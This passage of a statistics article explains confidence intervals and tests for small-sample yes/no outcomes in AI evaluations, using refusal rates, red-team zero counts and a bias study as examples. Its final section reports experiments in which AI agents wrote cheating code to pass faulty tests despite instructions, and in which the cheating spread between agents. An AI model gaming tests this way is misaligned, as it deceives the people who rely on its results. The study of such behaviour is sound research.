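Wilson's interval, from 1927, asks which true rates could plausibly have produced the data. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 SEs of the observed one, with the SE calculated from the candidate rate instead. Solving for the two limits gives

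[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 9 of 20, the centre is (0.45 + 0.096) / 1.192 = 0.458 and the margin is 0.200, so the interval is 26% to 66%. For 3 of 20 it is 5% to 36%. The centre is closer to 50% than the observed rate is, as if the researcher had added about two refusals and two non-refusals to the data.

Newcombe's method builds an interval for the difference from two Wilson intervals. The true difference is smallest when A's rate is near the bottom of its interval and B's is near the top. The method squares those two distances from the observed rates, adds them and takes the square root:

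lower limit = 0.30 − √[ (0.45 − 0.258)² + (0.360 − 0.15)² ] = 0.015

upper limit = 0.30 + √[ (0.658 − 0.45)² + (0.15 − 0.052)² ] = 0.530

The data are therefore compatible with a difference of about 2 to 53 points. The Agresti–Caffo interval is easier to calculate by hand. The researcher adds one refusal and one non-refusal to each condition, making 10 of 22 and 4 of 22, and applies the textbook formula to the new numbers, which gives 1 to 54 points.

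Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, calculated the exact coverage of these methods. With 10 observations per group and a true difference of 20 points, the textbook interval usually contained the true difference 92% to 94% of the time, and less often when a rate was below 5% or above 95%. It generally needed about 100 observations per group to reach 95%. The Newcombe and Agresti–Caffo intervals did well with 10 per group, and nearly equally well with 40. For groups under 30, Fagerland and colleagues prefer an exact method by Agresti and Min, which needs special software, but consider Newcombe and Agresti–Caffo good alternatives.

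### Why the methods disagree about the same twenty outputs

| Method | Result for 9 of 20 and 3 of 20 | Evidence of a difference at the 0.05 level? |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval for the difference | 3 to 57 points | Yes |
| Newcombe interval | 2 to 53 points | Yes |
| Agresti–Caffo interval | 1 to 54 points | Yes |
| Interval for Cohen's h | 0.06 to 1.30 | Yes |
| Katz interval for the ratio | 0.95 to 9.5 | No |
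| Chi-squared test | p = 0.04 | Yes |
| Fisher's exact test | p = 0.08 | No |

Fisher's exact test, the best-known test for small tables, takes the total of 12 refusals as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would split them at least as unevenly as 9 and 3. This gives a p-value of 8.2%. The next possible split, 10 and 2, has a p-value of 1.4%. Only splits at least as uneven as 10 and 2 are therefore significant at the 0.05 threshold, so with 12 refusals in total the test produces false positives 1.4% of the time instead of 5%. A variant called the mid-p test counts the observed split at half weight and gives p = 0.048 for the 9 and 3 split.

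A Bayesian comparison shows how cautious Fisher's test is. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the test matches an analysis whose priors assume the most extreme difference possible. In the refusal study, those priors would favour B having the higher refusal rate. With those priors, the probability that B's rate really is higher is 4.1%, half of Fisher's p-value. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the probability is 2.2%.

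Fagerland and colleagues describe a medical trial in which the choice of statistical method mattered. Among children whose hearts had stopped, 7 of 34 given a standard second dose of adrenaline survived for 24 hours, against 1 of 34 given a high dose. Fisher's test gives p = 0.054, while a mid-p test and a different exact test both give about 0.03. The odds ratio is 8.6, and the upper limit of its confidence interval ranges from 38 to 397 across the eight methods they compare. The difference in survival is 18 percentage points, and six of seven methods give an upper limit between 32 and 36 points. With so few survivors, the difference can be estimated much more precisely than the odds ratio.

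It is best to choose one of these methods in advance, because a researcher who runs several can pick the one that gives the preferred answer. In the refusal study, the disagreement about 0.05 matters less than it seems, because every interval for the difference runs from near zero to more than 50 points.

*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, shows how to report a behaviour that either happens or does not. Human raters found 6 safety failures in 72 cases in one condition and 1 in 72 under the plain model. The study reports these counts, the difference of 6.9 percentage points, a Newcombe interval from −0.6 to 15.7 points and a Fisher p-value of 0.116. It does not use the headline "six times as many failures", though that would be accurate, and it presents the difference only as a hypothesis for later work.

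### When the count is zero

If the model refuses 0 of 20 requests, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate runs from 0% to 16%. The upper limit for a zero count is z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / 23.84. The textbook SE is √(0 × 1/20) = 0, which gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if twenty outputs could prove that the model never refuses.

Doctors face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. The rule of three, a rule of thumb from medicine, puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 20 outputs the limit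 is 15%, slightly lower than Wilson's because all of the 5% error is on one side.

The same arithmetic applies to a perfect score on a safety test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model that gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without one. A test with 520 prompts and no harmful response is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1%. That result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the true rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it hardly helps to distinguish those two rates.

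A zero count also causes problems when comparing two systems. With 9 refusals in 20 under A and none in 20 under B, the ratio and the odds ratio are both infinite. A common fix adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, which gives an odds ratio of 34 with an interval from 1.8 to 637. Fagerland and colleagues warn that this interval's coverage can be too low when the true odds ratio is above about 8. The difference needs no such fix and is 45 percentage points, with a Newcombe interval from 20 to 66.

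### How the methods perform on simulated evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals for yes/no scores on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for 80,000 data sets across all rates. They measured each method's coverage and repeated the whole procedure five times.

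The textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation, and the bootstrap both had coverage well below the stated level. Even with 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Its coverage in smaller samples follows from the same assumption that every true rate is equally likely:

| Items | Coverage of the textbook 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
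| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 92.5% |

With three items, the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong half the time, and both the bootstrap interval and an interval based on the standard error then have zero width. Wilson's interval had close to the stated coverage at every sample size tested, including three. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which some software calls "exact", always has at least 95% coverage but is wider than necessary. For 9 refusals in 20, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 23% to 68%.

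These averages include both common and rare behaviours. If the true rate is 5%, as it might be in a safety test, a sample of 20 outputs has a 36% chance of containing no events. At this rate, the textbook interval covers the true rate in only 64% of studies, and Wilson's covers it in 92%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, and S of N outputs show the behaviour, the updated distribution for the true rate is

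Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

The beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, and any statistics package can find the points that cut 2.5% off each end. For 9 of 20 the distribution is Beta(10, 12) and the interval is 26% to 66%. The interval is 5% to 36% for 3 of 20 and 0.1% to 16% for 0 of 20. The first two match Wilson's intervals after rounding.

The Bayesian method also makes comparing conditions easy. The software draws a few thousand values from each condition's beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. The share of positive differences is the probability that A's true rate is higher, which is about 98% in the refusal study. In the simulated comparisons of two models, the Bayesian intervals had good coverage at every sample size, while the textbook interval had far too little coverage in small samples. An interval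 based on the t distribution had better coverage, but with few items it could be more than 100 percentage points wide.

### Paired decisions in a study of unmentioned biases

When the same prompts go to both conditions, any difference between the conditions comes only from the prompts on which the outcome changes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used this design to look for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning. They gave seven models job, loan and university applications in two versions that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender, and recorded which versions each model accepted. McNemar's test, the standard one for such data, compares how many decisions flipped in each direction.

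Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 biases and reported each as a difference in acceptance rates with an Agresti–Caffo confidence interval. The differences ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 points more often when the application described the applicant as belonging to an ethnic minority, with an interval from 2.7 to 9.3. GPT-4.1 approved loans 1.7 points more often for women, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.2.

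They also report the smallest difference that the tests could detect with 80% power, assuming that the decision flips in 20% of pairs:

| Pairs of applications | Smallest detectable difference at p < 0.05 (points) | At p < 0.001 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 800 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

The stricter threshold applies because the researchers tested 30 to 190 attributes per model and corrected for the number of tests. Few evaluations publish a table like this. It shows that finding no bias in 400 pairs would not rule out a bias of 5 points.

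All 52 biases passed the corrected test, but only 35 of the 52 intervals exclude zero. They disagree because the Agresti–Caffo formula used for the intervals is for independent groups and ignores the pairing. The loan result was 6.0 points, and its p-value of about 3 in 10 trillion implies that about 10% of decisions flipped. That gives a paired interval of roughly 4.4 to 7.6 points, half as wide as the published one.

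The effects that passed Arcuschin and colleagues' strict threshold are more likely to be overestimates, because the average effect is smaller than the 4 to 5 points their tests could reliably detect. The researchers describe their effects as lower bounds because the threshold removes borderline findings, but that is true only of the number of biases.

### Cheating among AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code that cheated could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

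Rates of 44% and 2% give a difference of 42 points, a ratio of 22, an odds ratio of about 38 and an h of 1.17. Rounding the 2% affects the ratio much more than the difference. The unrounded figure could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, so the ratio could be from 17 to 30, while the difference stays between 41 and 43 points. The main text does not give the number of agents in either group, so a reader cannot calculate a confidence interval. Vaid also planted only one cheater per network, so most agents' exposure depended on what other agents chose to do. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

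Other experiments assigned the conditions directly and reported counts. Among single agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams and were not told this. The difference is 38 percentage points, with a Newcombe interval from 24 to 51, but it can't be attributed to the message alone because the groups also differed in teamwork.

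Vaid also showed agents a record of their teammates' work containing either no accepted cheat or one. There were 78 agents in each condition, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7 | 67 | 77 | 9.6 | 62 | 1.76 |
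| gpt-5.6-luna | 34 | 75 | 53 | 2.2 | 32 | 1.30 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 13 | 45 | 41 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 0.88 |

The accepted cheat had a larger effect on gpt-5.6-terra than on gpt-5.6-luna by the ratio, but a smaller effect by the other three measures. Without seeing a cheat, gpt-5.6-luna already cheated 44% of the time, so its rate could not have tripled.

Most readers would learn more from the cheating rates in the two conditions than from Vaid's headline result, an odds ratio of 119 (interval 72 to 197) pooled from ten comparisons. That result does not mean agents were 119 times as likely to cheat. For a model that cheats 5% of the time alone, an odds ratio of 119 implies a rate of 86%, about 17 times as high. For one that cheats 44% of the time alone, it implies 99%, a little more than double.

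Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even in the 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Wilson's interval for 0 of 84 has an upper limit of 4.4%. But most of the experiments ran six agents on each of 14 problems, and if agents on the same problem always behave alike, the result is effectively 0 of 14, with an upper limit of 22%. The odds ratio is undefined when no agent cheats in either condition, so Vaid's supplementary meta-analysis, which gives an odds ratio of 63, drops such comparisons. Exposure had no effect in these comparisons, so leaving them out makes cheating look more contagious across models than it was. An average of differences in percentage points could have included them as zeros.
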